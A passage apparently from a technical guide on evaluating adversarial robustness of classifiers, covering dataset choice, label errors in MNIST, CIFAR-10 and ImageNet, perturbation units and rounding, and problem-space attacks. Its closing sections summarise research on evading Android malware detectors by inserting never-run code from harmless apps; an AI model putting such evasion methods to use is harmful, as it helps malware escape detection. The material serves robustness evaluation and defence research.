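| Fully connected network | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

MNIST networks were far more robust in all three cases. Much of the difference comes from the task, because networks that classified the digits in the blended images scored about three to six times as high as those that classified the objects. The images also matter, because the digit scores on blended images were about half those on plain MNIST. Kunhardt and colleagues attribute this to the more complex images, but blending also halves the contrast of the digits, so a perturbation of any fixed size has more effect.

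The study has two larger limitations. It used only FGSM, a weak attack, on networks without adversarial training. Also, only two of the eight non-zero budgets it tested were below 8/255, so the CIFAR-10 scores mostly come from perturbations much larger than researchers normally allow on that dataset.

### Changing the pixel values

Ding and colleagues took a different approach and altered each dataset in small steps. They blurred MNIST to make it less black and white, and pushed CIFAR-10 values towards 0 or 1, which they call saturation. The formula for a pixel x at saturation level p is:

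new x = 0.5 + sign(2x - 1) x |2x - 1|^(2/p) / 2

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged. At level 8, a pixel of 0.6 becomes about 0.83, and at infinity it becomes 1. People can still recognise the objects at moderate levels. For every version, Ding and colleagues trained one network normally and another with PGD, then tested both on images altered in the same way.

| Data | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
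|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest blur | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

The budgets were the usual 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Although the objects and their labels stayed the same throughout, going from the original CIFAR-10 to level 8 raised robust accuracy under adversarial training by about 35 points. It lowered the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network by less than 2 points.

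Ding and colleagues tested some explanations for this. Saturation leaves the attacker with fewer possible perturbations, because a pixel already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. But when they let the attacker move pixels outside that range, robust accuracy at level 8 stayed at 78.1%. Saturated images are also further apart, and distance between classes correlates with robustness but doesn't fully account for it either.

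The amount of training data explains part of the difference between the datasets. On the original CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 90.3% on its training images but only 43.2% on the test images, so it had learned to resist attacks mainly on images it had trained on. On MNIST the figures were 99.3% and 95.1%. When Ding and colleagues varied the size of the training set, robust accuracy on MNIST test images stopped improving at about 27,000 training images, while on CIFAR-10 it was still rising when they had used the whole training set.

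These experiments used one training method and one kind of attack, PGD with an L_infinity limit, which ran for only 10 steps on CIFAR-10. They show that a method's score can change dramatically with the data, but not whether the ranking of different methods would change, which someone comparing defences needs to know.

### Contrast and classes

Pan and Zufelt varied contrast on five datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes). They trained networks on images with half, normal and double contrast, and ran four attacks at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. On MNIST, clean accuracy was about 98% at every contrast. Under attack, the half-contrast network's accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower than the others' at 2/255, and the gap grew to 33 points under FGSM at 16/255. Higher contrast usually helped on CIFAR-10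 and CIFAR-100 too, although double contrast was sometimes worse than normal at 16/255.

This is partly arithmetic. Halving the contrast halves the difference between any two pixels, so a perturbation of 8/255 on the faded image is equivalent to one of 16/255 on the original. A fixed budget therefore allows a stronger attack on a low-contrast dataset.

Pan and Zufelt also varied image size. Without a defence, networks were generally more robust with smaller images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-100 they were most robust at the original size. None of the networks had adversarial training, and on ImageNet the attacks reduced accuracy to below 5% in every condition, too low for a useful comparison. Pan and Zufelt also tested two defences that compress or smooth the image, but Athalye and colleagues had already broken both on ImageNet.

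There is less evidence about classes. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) started with a ten-class image task and added 5 or 10 classes that were either similar to the existing ones or clearly different. Predictions were generally more stable when the added classes were different. The study's perturbations weren't limited by an L_p norm, so the result may not hold for L_p attacks. It does fit the intuition that a smaller perturbation is needed to make a model confuse a beaver with an otter (both are classes in CIFAR-100) than with a lorry.

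None of the three older studies seems to have been directly replicated in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), which repeated a related 2019 experiment by Ilyas and others on CIFAR-10. The experiment alters the training images so that they mostly contain the features an adversarially trained model relies on, but leaves the test images unaltered. Ordinary training on these images made a network somewhat more robust, but at the usual budget of 8/255 its robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Altering the training images is evidently not enough to replace adversarial training at that budget. Ding and colleagues got their much larger effect by using adversarial training and altering the test images as well.

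### Testing a defence on the larger dataset

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference. If a paper claimed robustness on MNIST and on another dataset, they attacked the defence only on the larger one. They don't explain why, but they describe MNIST as much easier than CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as much harder.

The rule makes sense for someone trying to refute a claim. If a paper says that a defence works on both datasets, one failure disproves it, and a failure is more likely on the harder dataset. If the defence survived on MNIST, the nearly black-and-white pixels could be the reason. The rule is less suitable for people proposing a defence, because they have to show that it works, and a test on MNIST can show early, with little compute, that it doesn't.

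Under this rule, Athalye and colleagues tested six defences on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one on MNIST. Seven of the nine relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, and new attacks broke six of those completely. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept an accuracy of 55%, but it had to be tested on MNIST because its developers had not claimed that it worked on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues warn that defences tested on different datasets are difficult to compare, so this result doesn't make Defense-GAN the best of the seven.

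### CIFAR-10, ImageNet or the system's own data

CIFAR-10 is useful largely because MNIST is too easy and ImageNet takes much more compute. ImageNet has 1.2 million images, about 24 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set, and at the usual 224×224 pixels each image has 49 times as many values. One pass through the data therefore involves over 1,000 times as many numbers. The PGD steps in adversarial training multiply the computation further.

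The heavy computation ImageNet requires also affects how many images researchers test. Athalye and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images on CIFAR-10 but only 1,000 on ImageNet. When robust accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 images and about 1 point with 10,000, so a small difference between two ImageNet defences may be due to chance.

CIFAR-10's other advantage is that so many people already use it. A researcher with a new defence can compare it with the models on the public leaderboard. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, chose CIFAR-10 for a comparison of nine defences partly because seven of them were already set up for it. They avoided MNIST because they worried that every defence might do well on it. They added Fashion-MNIST, partly to see whether the defences could adapt to a dataset that many weren't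 designed for.

CIFAR-10 is still in regular use. *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers* (2025) uses it to study the effect of repeated images in the training set, with and without adversarial training. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) uses it to study how to shrink a training set to a few images per class so that a network trained on them normally is also robust. Two papers can't show how often the field uses each dataset, and there doesn't seem to be a recent count.

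ImageNet is closer to the photographs that deployed systems handle. An early survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), called it the best dataset available for evaluating attacks, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 are so small and simple that they are easy to attack and to defend. But Athalye and colleagues point out that, with 1,000 classes, an error such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much, so on ImageNet they required the attack to produce a randomly chosen wrong class. Such a targeted attack is harder to carry out, so its success is more convincing. A defender should still report untargeted attacks, because they are harder to resist.

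Choosing a dataset that is harder to classify doesn't guarantee a harder test of robustness. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST with a version that keeps only the outlines of the clothes:

| Data | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

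The outlines are harder to classify, but they are pure black and white, so adversarial training works much better on them. Fashion-MNIST, which contains greys, behaves more like CIFAR-10. This supports Mahmood and colleagues' decision to use it instead of MNIST.

Anyone who wants to know how robust a particular system is should test it on its own data. Ding and colleagues made CIFAR-10 images lighter or darker, as a different camera or exposure might, and retrained their networks each time. Clean accuracy with ordinary training barely changed, but robust accuracy with adversarial training varied widely. A company that trains on darker or lower-contrast photographs than those in CIFAR-10 can't assume that a published method will achieve its published score. However, outsiders often can't obtain the company's images, so they can't repeat the test or compare the result with other work. Running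 the same evaluation on CIFAR-10 as well would give them a result they can check.

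## Checking the labels of the dataset

Robust accuracy compares a model's predictions with the dataset's labels, some of which are wrong. Known errors affect fewer than 1 in 100 test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, but about 1 in 8 in ImageNet.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous images

A label is wrong if the image doesn't show that class. If a picture labelled "dog" shows a dog and a cat, the label is right but incomplete, and a model that answers "cat" hasn't made a mistake. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls these two problems noisy labels and missing labels. Other images are so unclear that people can't agree on what they show.

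MNIST is unusual because its labels come from the writing process, as *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) points out. The label of an illegible digit can therefore correctly record what the writer meant, even if no reader could guess it.

Asking many people to label each image helps separate wrong labels from ambiguous images. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) published the distribution of about 50 human votes for every CIFAR-10 test image. If 48 of 50 people see a cat in an image labelled "dog", the label is almost certainly wrong, whereas a 26 to 24 split means the image is ambiguous. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used these votes to score the uncertainty of each label, and over 80% of the images scored below 0.1. But the images that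 classifiers got wrong tended to have more uncertain labels, and this tendency was stronger for more accurate classifiers.

### How many test labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten test sets for label errors. They first used an algorithm from *Confident Learning* (2019). It uses a model's predicted probabilities for images the model hasn't trained on to estimate how many images of one class carry the label of another. It then flags that many images, starting with those where another class's predicted probability exceeds the given label's by the most.

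Five crowd workers then judged whether each flagged image showed the given label, the model's predicted label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label alone.

| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate | Another label is right | Both are right | Neither is right | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 | – | 3 | 2 |
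| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 | 20 | 37 | 210 |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |

Most of the CIFAR-10 "errors" are disputes, since the workers reached no majority on 32 of the 54. The rates also leave out any errors that the algorithm didn't flag. To estimate how many it had missed on ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes. The experts found problems with 16% of these images, which brings the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. But more than half of the problem images showed both classes. If such images are left out, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

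In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) labelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch. (Researchers test on the validation set because the official test set's labels aren't public.) Seven trained annotators marked every object that a person would notice straight away.

| What the image shows | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class, original label right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
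| One ImageNet class, original label wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, original label among them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes, original label not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong in the second, fourth and fifth rows, which total 12.1%. Some of these errors are subtle. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, as the annotators confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

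The new labels may also be wrong, because the annotators weren't experts on species and saw suggestions from models that may have influenced them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared these labels with ReaL, an earlier relabelling of the same images. After leaving out images that the annotators were unsure about, Guo found an error rate in the original labels of 11.1% using the new labels and 15.7% using ReaL. The two sets of labels agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. For CIFAR-10, Guo found that the most common human answer differed from the label on 0.8% of images.

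### How a mislabelled image enters the score

Suppose a test image shows a cat but is labeled "dog". The table compares the score the evaluator records with the score the model would get if the label were "cat".

| Answer before the attack | Answer under attack | Recorded: clean | Recorded: robust | With the true label: clean | With the true label: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | always cat | wrong | failure | right | success |
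| cat | sometimes another class | wrong | failure | right | failure |
| dog | always dog | right | success | wrong | failure |
| dog | cat | right | failure | wrong | failure |
| dog | frog | right | failure | wrong | failure |
| frog | anything | wrong | failure | wrong | failure |

In the top row, the model is right under every perturbation, but the evaluator counts it as wrong before any attack. In the fourth row, the attacker changes the model's answer from wrong to right, and the evaluator records a successful attack. The robust score for that row is still accurate because the model was wrong before the attack, but clean accuracy and the attack success rate are both too high.

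Robust accuracy itself is wrong only in the first and third rows, which pull in opposite directions. Let w be the share of test images with a wrong label. Of those images, let a be the share on which the model always gives the true class, and b the share on which it always gives the wrong label. Then:

recorded robust accuracy = corrected robust accuracy + w x (b - a)

The error is therefore at most w. The gap between two models can be off by up to 2w if one always predicts the true class on the mislabeled images and the other always predicts their wrong labels.

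### The ceiling for a perfect classifier

A classifier that is always right, even under attack, has a = 1 and b = 0. It is scored as wrong on every mislabelled image, so its recorded robust accuracy is 1 - w.

| Test set | Source of the error rate | Wrong labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Northcutt and colleagues | 0.15% | 99.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Northcutt and colleagues | 0.54% | 99.46% |
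| CIFAR-10 | Guo, from human votes | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Northcutt and colleagues | 5.85% | 94.15% |
| ImageNet | Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers | 5.83% | 94.17% |
| ImageNet | Volkov and colleagues | 12.1% | 87.9% |
| ImageNet | Guo, from ReaL | 15.7% | 84.3% |

Images with several correct classes can further lower a perfect classifier's score. They make up 30.6% of the ImageNet images in Volkov and colleagues' count. If the classifier named the labelled class on only half of them, its score would fall from 87.9% to about 72.6%.

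Label errors in CIFAR-10 cap robust accuracy far above what any published model has reached. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous best. Label errors of 0.54% to 0.8% could change the gap between two models by at most 1.1 to 1.6 points, so they can't account for that lead, although they could account for a lead of half a point. The paper also finds that the perturbation itself can make the original label wrong, which limits accuracy more than label errors do.

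Label errors are a bigger concern on ImageNet. There doesn't seem to be a comparison of robust ImageNet models on corrected labels, but Volkov and colleagues compared ten models without an attack, and correcting the labels changed the ranking of some. SigLIP2-g, a model trained on images with text, was 0.3 points behind the image classifier EffNetV2 on the original labels and 0.8 points ahead on the new ones. A lead of a point or less is weak evidence that one robust ImageNet model is better than another.

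A model can also score higher than a perfect classifier by learning the dataset's labelling mistakes. The best of the ten models, EVA-02, matched 91.3% of the original labels on images that show at least one ImageNet class. A perfect classifier could match at most 91.4% of them. But EVA-02 made many real mistakes, so it must have come this close by repeating wrong labels. The published figures imply that it repeated the wrong label on at least a third of the 4,150 mislabelled images in that group.

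Northcutt and colleagues found the same pattern in 34 ImageNet models. On the images where the crowd workers had agreed on a different label, NASNet ranked first with the original labels but 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. These images are a small part of the test set, and correcting their labels barely changed the overall ranking.

### Mislabelled training images

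Label errors in the training set affect the model itself, because a large network can usually fit its training data perfectly, including the wrong labels. Suppose it has learned to classify a training picture of a cat as "dog". That picture is then an adversarial example for any other cat picture within epsilon of it. If the network also classifies images close to the training picture as "dog", even more cat pictures are vulnerable.

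The risk depends on how many training images are close to the test image. Let q be the chance that a randomly drawn training image shows the same class as the test image and is within epsilon of it. With n training images, a share eta of them mislabelled at random, the chance of at least one mislabelled neighbour is:

1 - (1 - eta x q)^n

A larger budget raises q. For 50,000 training images:

| Average number of neighbours within epsilon | 1% of labels wrong | 10% of labels wrong |
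|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) turned this reasoning into a theorem. It assumes that a limited number of balls of radius rho contain a share c1 of all the data, that each ball is reasonably likely to contain a random data point, and that all the data in a ball have the same true class. Each training label is flipped independently with probability eta, and the classifier fits every training label. With enough training data, every ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled training point. Two points in the same ball are at most 2 x rho apart, so an attacker with that budget succeeds on at least a share c1 of inputs.

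The number of training points required is (k / (eta x c2)) x ln(k / delta), where k is the number of balls, eta is the fraction of wrong labels, c2/k is the smallest probability of any ball, and delta is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 balls, c1 and c2 of 0.9, and a delta of 5%, about 84,000 points are enough when 1% of labels are wrong. The attacker then succeeds on at least 90% of inputs for any type of classifier.

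Real images may not form such balls. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) drop the assumptions about dense balls and single classes. They choose any bounded region of the input space and count the balls of radius epsilon/2 needed to cover it. If the training set is large enough compared with that number, any classifier that fits all the labels is vulnerable on at least a quarter of the data in the region.

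But the number of balls is usually enormous. If the region is the whole space of possible MNIST images, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that a budget of 0.2 would require around 10^784 training images. They also prove that no theorem covering every classifier and every dataset can do much better. On one artificial dataset with d dimensions, when d is large, a classifier can fit 1.01^d mislabelled points and still be almost perfectly robust, by predicting the wrong label only in a tiny region around each one. With as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion.

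### What happens in real networks

In experiments, label noise makes networks more vulnerable to attack with far less data than the theorem of Paleka and Sanyal requires. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to part of the MNIST training set and trained networks in the ordinary way. As the share of random labels grew, the error rate under PGD rose sharply, while the error rate on unperturbed images rose much more slowly.

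A simpler experiment used one image of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels. When the pixel noise was weak, the examples were so similar that the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels, and it stayed robust. With stronger pixel noise, it memorised them and became vulnerable, even at some rates of label error where it still classified almost every unperturbed test image correctly. This is good evidence that wrong labels make the network vulnerable only when it memorises them.

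Paleka and Sanyal suspect that when a real neural network fits a mislabelled point, it also changes its prediction across a wide area around that point. A few label errors could then make many inputs vulnerable to evasion attacks. They prove that this happens in a constructed two-dimensional example, but for neural networks it remains a conjecture.

Random label errors also exaggerate the harm to robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by human annotators, with about 9% of the labels wrong. Under PGD, these networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels, while networks trained with the same share of random errors were less robust. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few close neighbours, so each mistake makes fewer test images vulnerable to attack. The experiment used only ordinary training, so it doesn't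 show how human errors affect adversarial training.

Adversarial training avoids some of the damage from wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinarily trained network fitted all of the random labels, while an adversarially trained one did not fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. It still fitted most of the random labels, since 15% of the full training set is 9,000 images. Adversarial training also tends not to fit unusual images with correct labels, which helps explain why it lowers clean accuracy.

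Theoretical results differ on whether fitting wrong labels makes a model vulnerable. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still be close to the best possible robustness against moderate perturbations. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a setting in which the true model is robust, but a model that fits the noise is extremely vulnerable. The outcome depends on the training method and the data, so an evaluator can't predict the damage from the share of wrong labels alone.

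### Softer labels in adversarial training

A soft label gives each class a probability instead of naming a single class. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the human votes for CIFAR-10 and report that this made the networks more robust to attacks.

*Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that adversarial training creates label noise even when every original label is correct, because each perturbed image keeps the full label of the original even though the perturbation may have made its class less clear. The paper connects this noise to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but not on the test images. In its experiments, the gradients during robust overfitting behaved much as they do when a network memorises wrong labels in ordinary training.

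Their method, self-guided label refinement, mixes the original label with a running average of the model's own predictions:

new label = r x average prediction + (1 - r) x original label

If the label is "cat", the average prediction is 60% cat and 40% dog, and r is 0.5, the new label is 80% cat and 20% dog. Yu and colleagues report robust accuracy of up to 56.4% and a gap as small as 0.4 points between training and test images. They say spreading some probability evenly over all classes is unreliable against strong perturbations, because it treats a dog and a lorry as equally plausible alternatives to a cat.

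More detailed labels may also improve robustness. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and another on the broader groups those classes belong to. When they scored both on the broader groups, the network trained on the 100 classes was more robust at every budget they tested, although neither had adversarial training.

None of these experiments corrects human errors in a training set and then repeats adversarial training on it, so they don't show what cleaning the labels would achieve. Sanyal and colleagues also warn that removing wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust.

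### A procedure for checking the labels

An evaluator can check a test set in five steps.

1. **Look for an existing relabelling.** CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already have them. For a company's own data, the evaluator will have to do the work.
2. **Review a random sample, as well as any images that an algorithm flags.** Northcutt and colleagues found that flagged ImageNet images were 2.6 times as likely to have a wrong label as unflagged ones, so flagging finds errors efficiently. Only the random sample shows how many errors the algorithm missed.
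3. **Have at least two people label each image without seeing the evaluated model's answer.** The ImageNet experts spent 67 seconds per image on average, so two people reviewing 500 images need about 19 hours in total. Models can suggest labels, but people should decide. One model that Pang and colleagues tested labelled an oak tree "apple".
4. **Sort the disputed images into wrong, incomplete and ambiguous labels.** The evaluator should fix these decisions before comparing models and apply them to every model.
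5. **Run the attack again wherever a label has changed.** The attack tries to move the model away from a particular label, so the old result doesn't apply. If the model's original answer now counts as correct, the evaluator may never have attacked that image at all.

Reviewing only the images that a model misclassifies gives a biased sample of the label errors. It finds errors that lower the model's measured accuracy but misses those that raise it, such as the one in the third row of the cat and dog table. It also overestimates the dataset's error rate. Guo found wrong labels on 28% of the ImageNet images that one standard network misclassified, and on 61% of those that all 66 networks in one group misclassified. A test set of "hard" images may therefore have a much higher rate of label errors than the dataset it came from.

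The estimated error rate needs a margin of error. If reviewers find 3 wrong labels in a random sample of 300, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. An automatic estimate can be further off. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), estimating the error rate from how often the model disagreed with the labels of held-out CIFAR-10 images gave figures 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points too high. That excess can be several times CIFAR-10's actual error rate. Reliable figures for individual classes require much larger samples. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) needed a median of 3,850 to 6,550 reviewed labels, depending on the sampling method, to reach its target precision for the three worst classes in a noisy version of CIFAR-10.

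Guo recommends reporting accuracy on corrected labels next to the original figure. When reviewers can't agree on a correction, the evaluator can report the score without the disputed images, and then the range it could take if the model failed or succeeded on all of them. Here are two invented examples, with error rates similar to those of the real datasets:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
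| Test images | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct under attack, original labels | 5,400 (54.0%) | 450 (45.0%) |
| Disputed images | 80 | 120 |
| Disputed images counted as correct under attack | 30 | 40 |
| Robust accuracy without disputed images | 5,370/9,920 = 54.1% | 410/880 = 46.6% |
| Range if all disputed images fail or all succeed | 53.7% to 54.5% | 41.0% to 53.0% |
| 95% margin from the number of test images | ±1.0 point | ±3.1 points |

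The disputed labels matter less than the limited number of test images in the CIFAR-10 example, but more in the ImageNet example. Testing more ImageNet images wouldn't narrow the range, because the share of disputed labels would stay about the same.

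## Choosing the input representation

A perturbation budget limits how much the numbers representing an input can change, so the evaluator has to choose a representation. A photograph can be represented as brightness levels from 0 to 255, values between 0 and 1, or the rescaled values that a network receives, and the same perturbation has a different size in each. For a program or a loan application, the numbers only summarise the real object, and an attacker may not be able to produce an object that matches the changed numbers.

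### The units of a pixel

Many developers rescale images before the network receives them. They subtract a mean m from each pixel value x and divide by a standard deviation s:

rescaled value = (x - m) / s

Changing the rescaled value by epsilon changes the original pixel by s × epsilon. Suppose s is 0.25, and an evaluator who wants a budget of 8/255 on the original pixels applies it to the rescaled values by mistake. Each original pixel can then change by only 0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255, so the model looks more robust than it is. The correct budget for the rescaled values is 32/255.

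Rescaling also changes the range of valid values. If m is 0.5, black becomes -2 and white becomes 2. An attack that still forces every value between 0 and 1 turns black pixels mid-grey, which is a change of 0.5 and far over budget. This mistake makes the model look less robust than it is. Developers also often use a different s for each colour, so a single budget on the rescaled values allows larger changes to some colours than to others. An evaluator can avoid these problems by treating the rescaling as the first layer of the model and attacking the original values, which lie between 0 and 1.

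Step sizes need the same care. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) rescaled features of phishing sites in this way and tested L_infinity budgets up to 0.3. At 0.3, accuracy was 30% under FGSM but about 72% under PGD, even though PGD should be the stronger attack. They attribute this to an interaction between projection and the rescaled features. A simpler explanation is that their PGD took 10 steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM used the full 0.3.

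### Valid values and rounding

A pixel at level 250 can rise by at most 5 levels, however large the perturbation budget is. Attacks usually compute with decimals, so saving the result as an image file rounds every value to the nearest level. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) note this problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*.

With a budget of 8/255, rounding can't push a pixel over the limit, because the original value and the limit are both whole levels. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so a pixel changed by the full budget rounds to a change of 8 levels, which is slightly over the limit.

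Rounding can also erase a perturbation. If an attacker spreads an L_2 perturbation of 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, each value changes by about a third of a level, and rounding removes the whole perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the same perturbation changes each value by about 2.3 levels, and most of it survives. Real attacks concentrate on some pixels, so rounding rarely removes everything. But it can easily make a minimum-norm attack fail, because such an attack only just crosses the boundary between two classes. The evaluator should save each adversarial example as an image, load it again, and check the size of the perturbation and the model's prediction.

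### Before or after resizing

Someone who uploads a photograph controls the file, but the system may crop, shrink or compress it before classifying it. An evaluation that perturbs the preprocessed 224 x 224 array assumes that the attacker can modify the image after these steps.

Suppose the system halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. To change one value in the small image by 8/255, the attacker can change all four pixels in the full-size image by 8/255. The perturbation has the same L_infinity size in both images, but its L_2 size is twice as large in the full-size one. If the system instead keeps one pixel from each block, the attacker only has to change those pixels. Attackers who know how a system shrinks images can exploit this in what Pierazzi and colleagues call scaling attacks.

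Cropping makes any change outside the crop useless to the attacker, and compression can remove some of the fine detail an attack depends on. To measure the robustness of the whole system, the evaluator should treat these steps as part of the model and apply the budget to the uploaded file. Compression interferes with gradients because it involves rounding, so the attack needs an approximate gradient like the one Athalye and colleagues describe. Cropping and averaging don't have this problem.

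### Feature space and problem space

A malware detector rarely receives the program itself. It receives a list of features computed from the program, such as the permissions that an app requests. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of feature lists the feature space. A function phi, the feature mapping, converts an object z into its features x:

x = phi(z)

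In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a perturbation delta that makes the model misclassify x + delta. To use the result, they have to build an object with the features x + delta, which is difficult because the feature mapping phi usually can't be reversed. *REPLICANT* (2026) notes that extracting features from real programs often loses information. The mapping also has no gradient, so the attacker can't work backwards from the features to the code as they could from a network's output to the pixels.

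Pierazzi and colleagues say that anyone designing a problem-space attack should state four kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What it covers | Photograph | Android malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | how the attacker can alter the object | set pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255 | add code from harmless apps |
| Preserved semantics | what has to stay the same | the class that the image shows | the malicious behaviour |
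| Plausibility | what the object has to look like to a person | the original photograph | a real, working app |
| Robustness to preprocessing | which automatic processing the attack has to survive | compression | removal of unused code |

Researchers usually use an L_p limit to ensure that an altered image keeps its meaning and looks plausible, but no norm on a program's features ensures either property. Deciding whether two programs behave identically is impossible in general, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat them as equivalent if they pass the same set of tests. Plausibility often needs human judgement. For example, researchers who disguised who had written a piece of source code surveyed developers to find out whether the altered code looked natural.

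Meeting these constraints usually changes other features as well. If T is the sequence of changes that the attacker makes to the object, the detector receives:

phi(T(z)) = x + delta + eta

Pierazzi and colleagues call eta the side-effect features. They don't follow the gradient, so they can help the attack or hinder it.

### An L_0 budget for Android malware

DREBIN, an Android malware detector, uses features that are 1 if an app contains a particular component, such as a permission, web address or screen, and 0 if it doesn't. An L_0 budget of 20 lets the attacker switch up to 20 of these features on or off. The other norms add little here. Switching k features gives an L_1 norm of k and an L_2 norm of √k. The L_infinity norm is 1 for any change, so a budget below 1 forbids every attack and a budget of 1 allows every feature to change.

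Many feature lists within the L_0 budget match no working malware. Suppose an app makes money by secretly sending texts to premium-rate numbers. A feature-space attack might switch off the feature for the function that sends these texts. That is an L_0 change of only 1, but without the function the app can no longer send them.

Adding a feature can also fail. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the attacker wants to add a single web address. One existing tool copied in a section of code around the address, including a function call that the attack didn't need. Another put the address in a part of memory that can't hold text, which broke the app.

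Pierazzi and colleagues' attack only adds code to the malware. It copies pieces of code from harmless apps and puts them behind conditions that are always false, so the new code never runs but the detector still finds its features. They tested the attack on DREBIN and on Sec-SVM, a version that spreads its decision over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. The attack evaded both detectors every time, excluding the apps on which their software crashed. Changing the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

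Evading Sec-SVM required changing more than 50 features on average. In an earlier malware study, Grosse, Papernot and others (2017) had limited the attacker to 20. Under that limit, Sec-SVM would look robust to many attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues could carry out in minutes. An L_0 ball can therefore include feature lists that match no working malware and leave out some that an attacker can easily produce. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM had similar general statistics to those that evaded DREBIN, so changing more features didn't mean changing the program much more.

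The 100% success rate is probably too high. Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered apps installed and started, but Scano and colleagues argue that such tests can't show whether the malicious behaviour survived, and they rate the share of working apps from this attack as low. Their own attack makes smaller changes and compares each app's behaviour before and after. They still report high evasion rates, so the detectors are vulnerable despite the flaws in the earlier method. The attack also roughly halved the number of detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal.

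### Fraud and loan records

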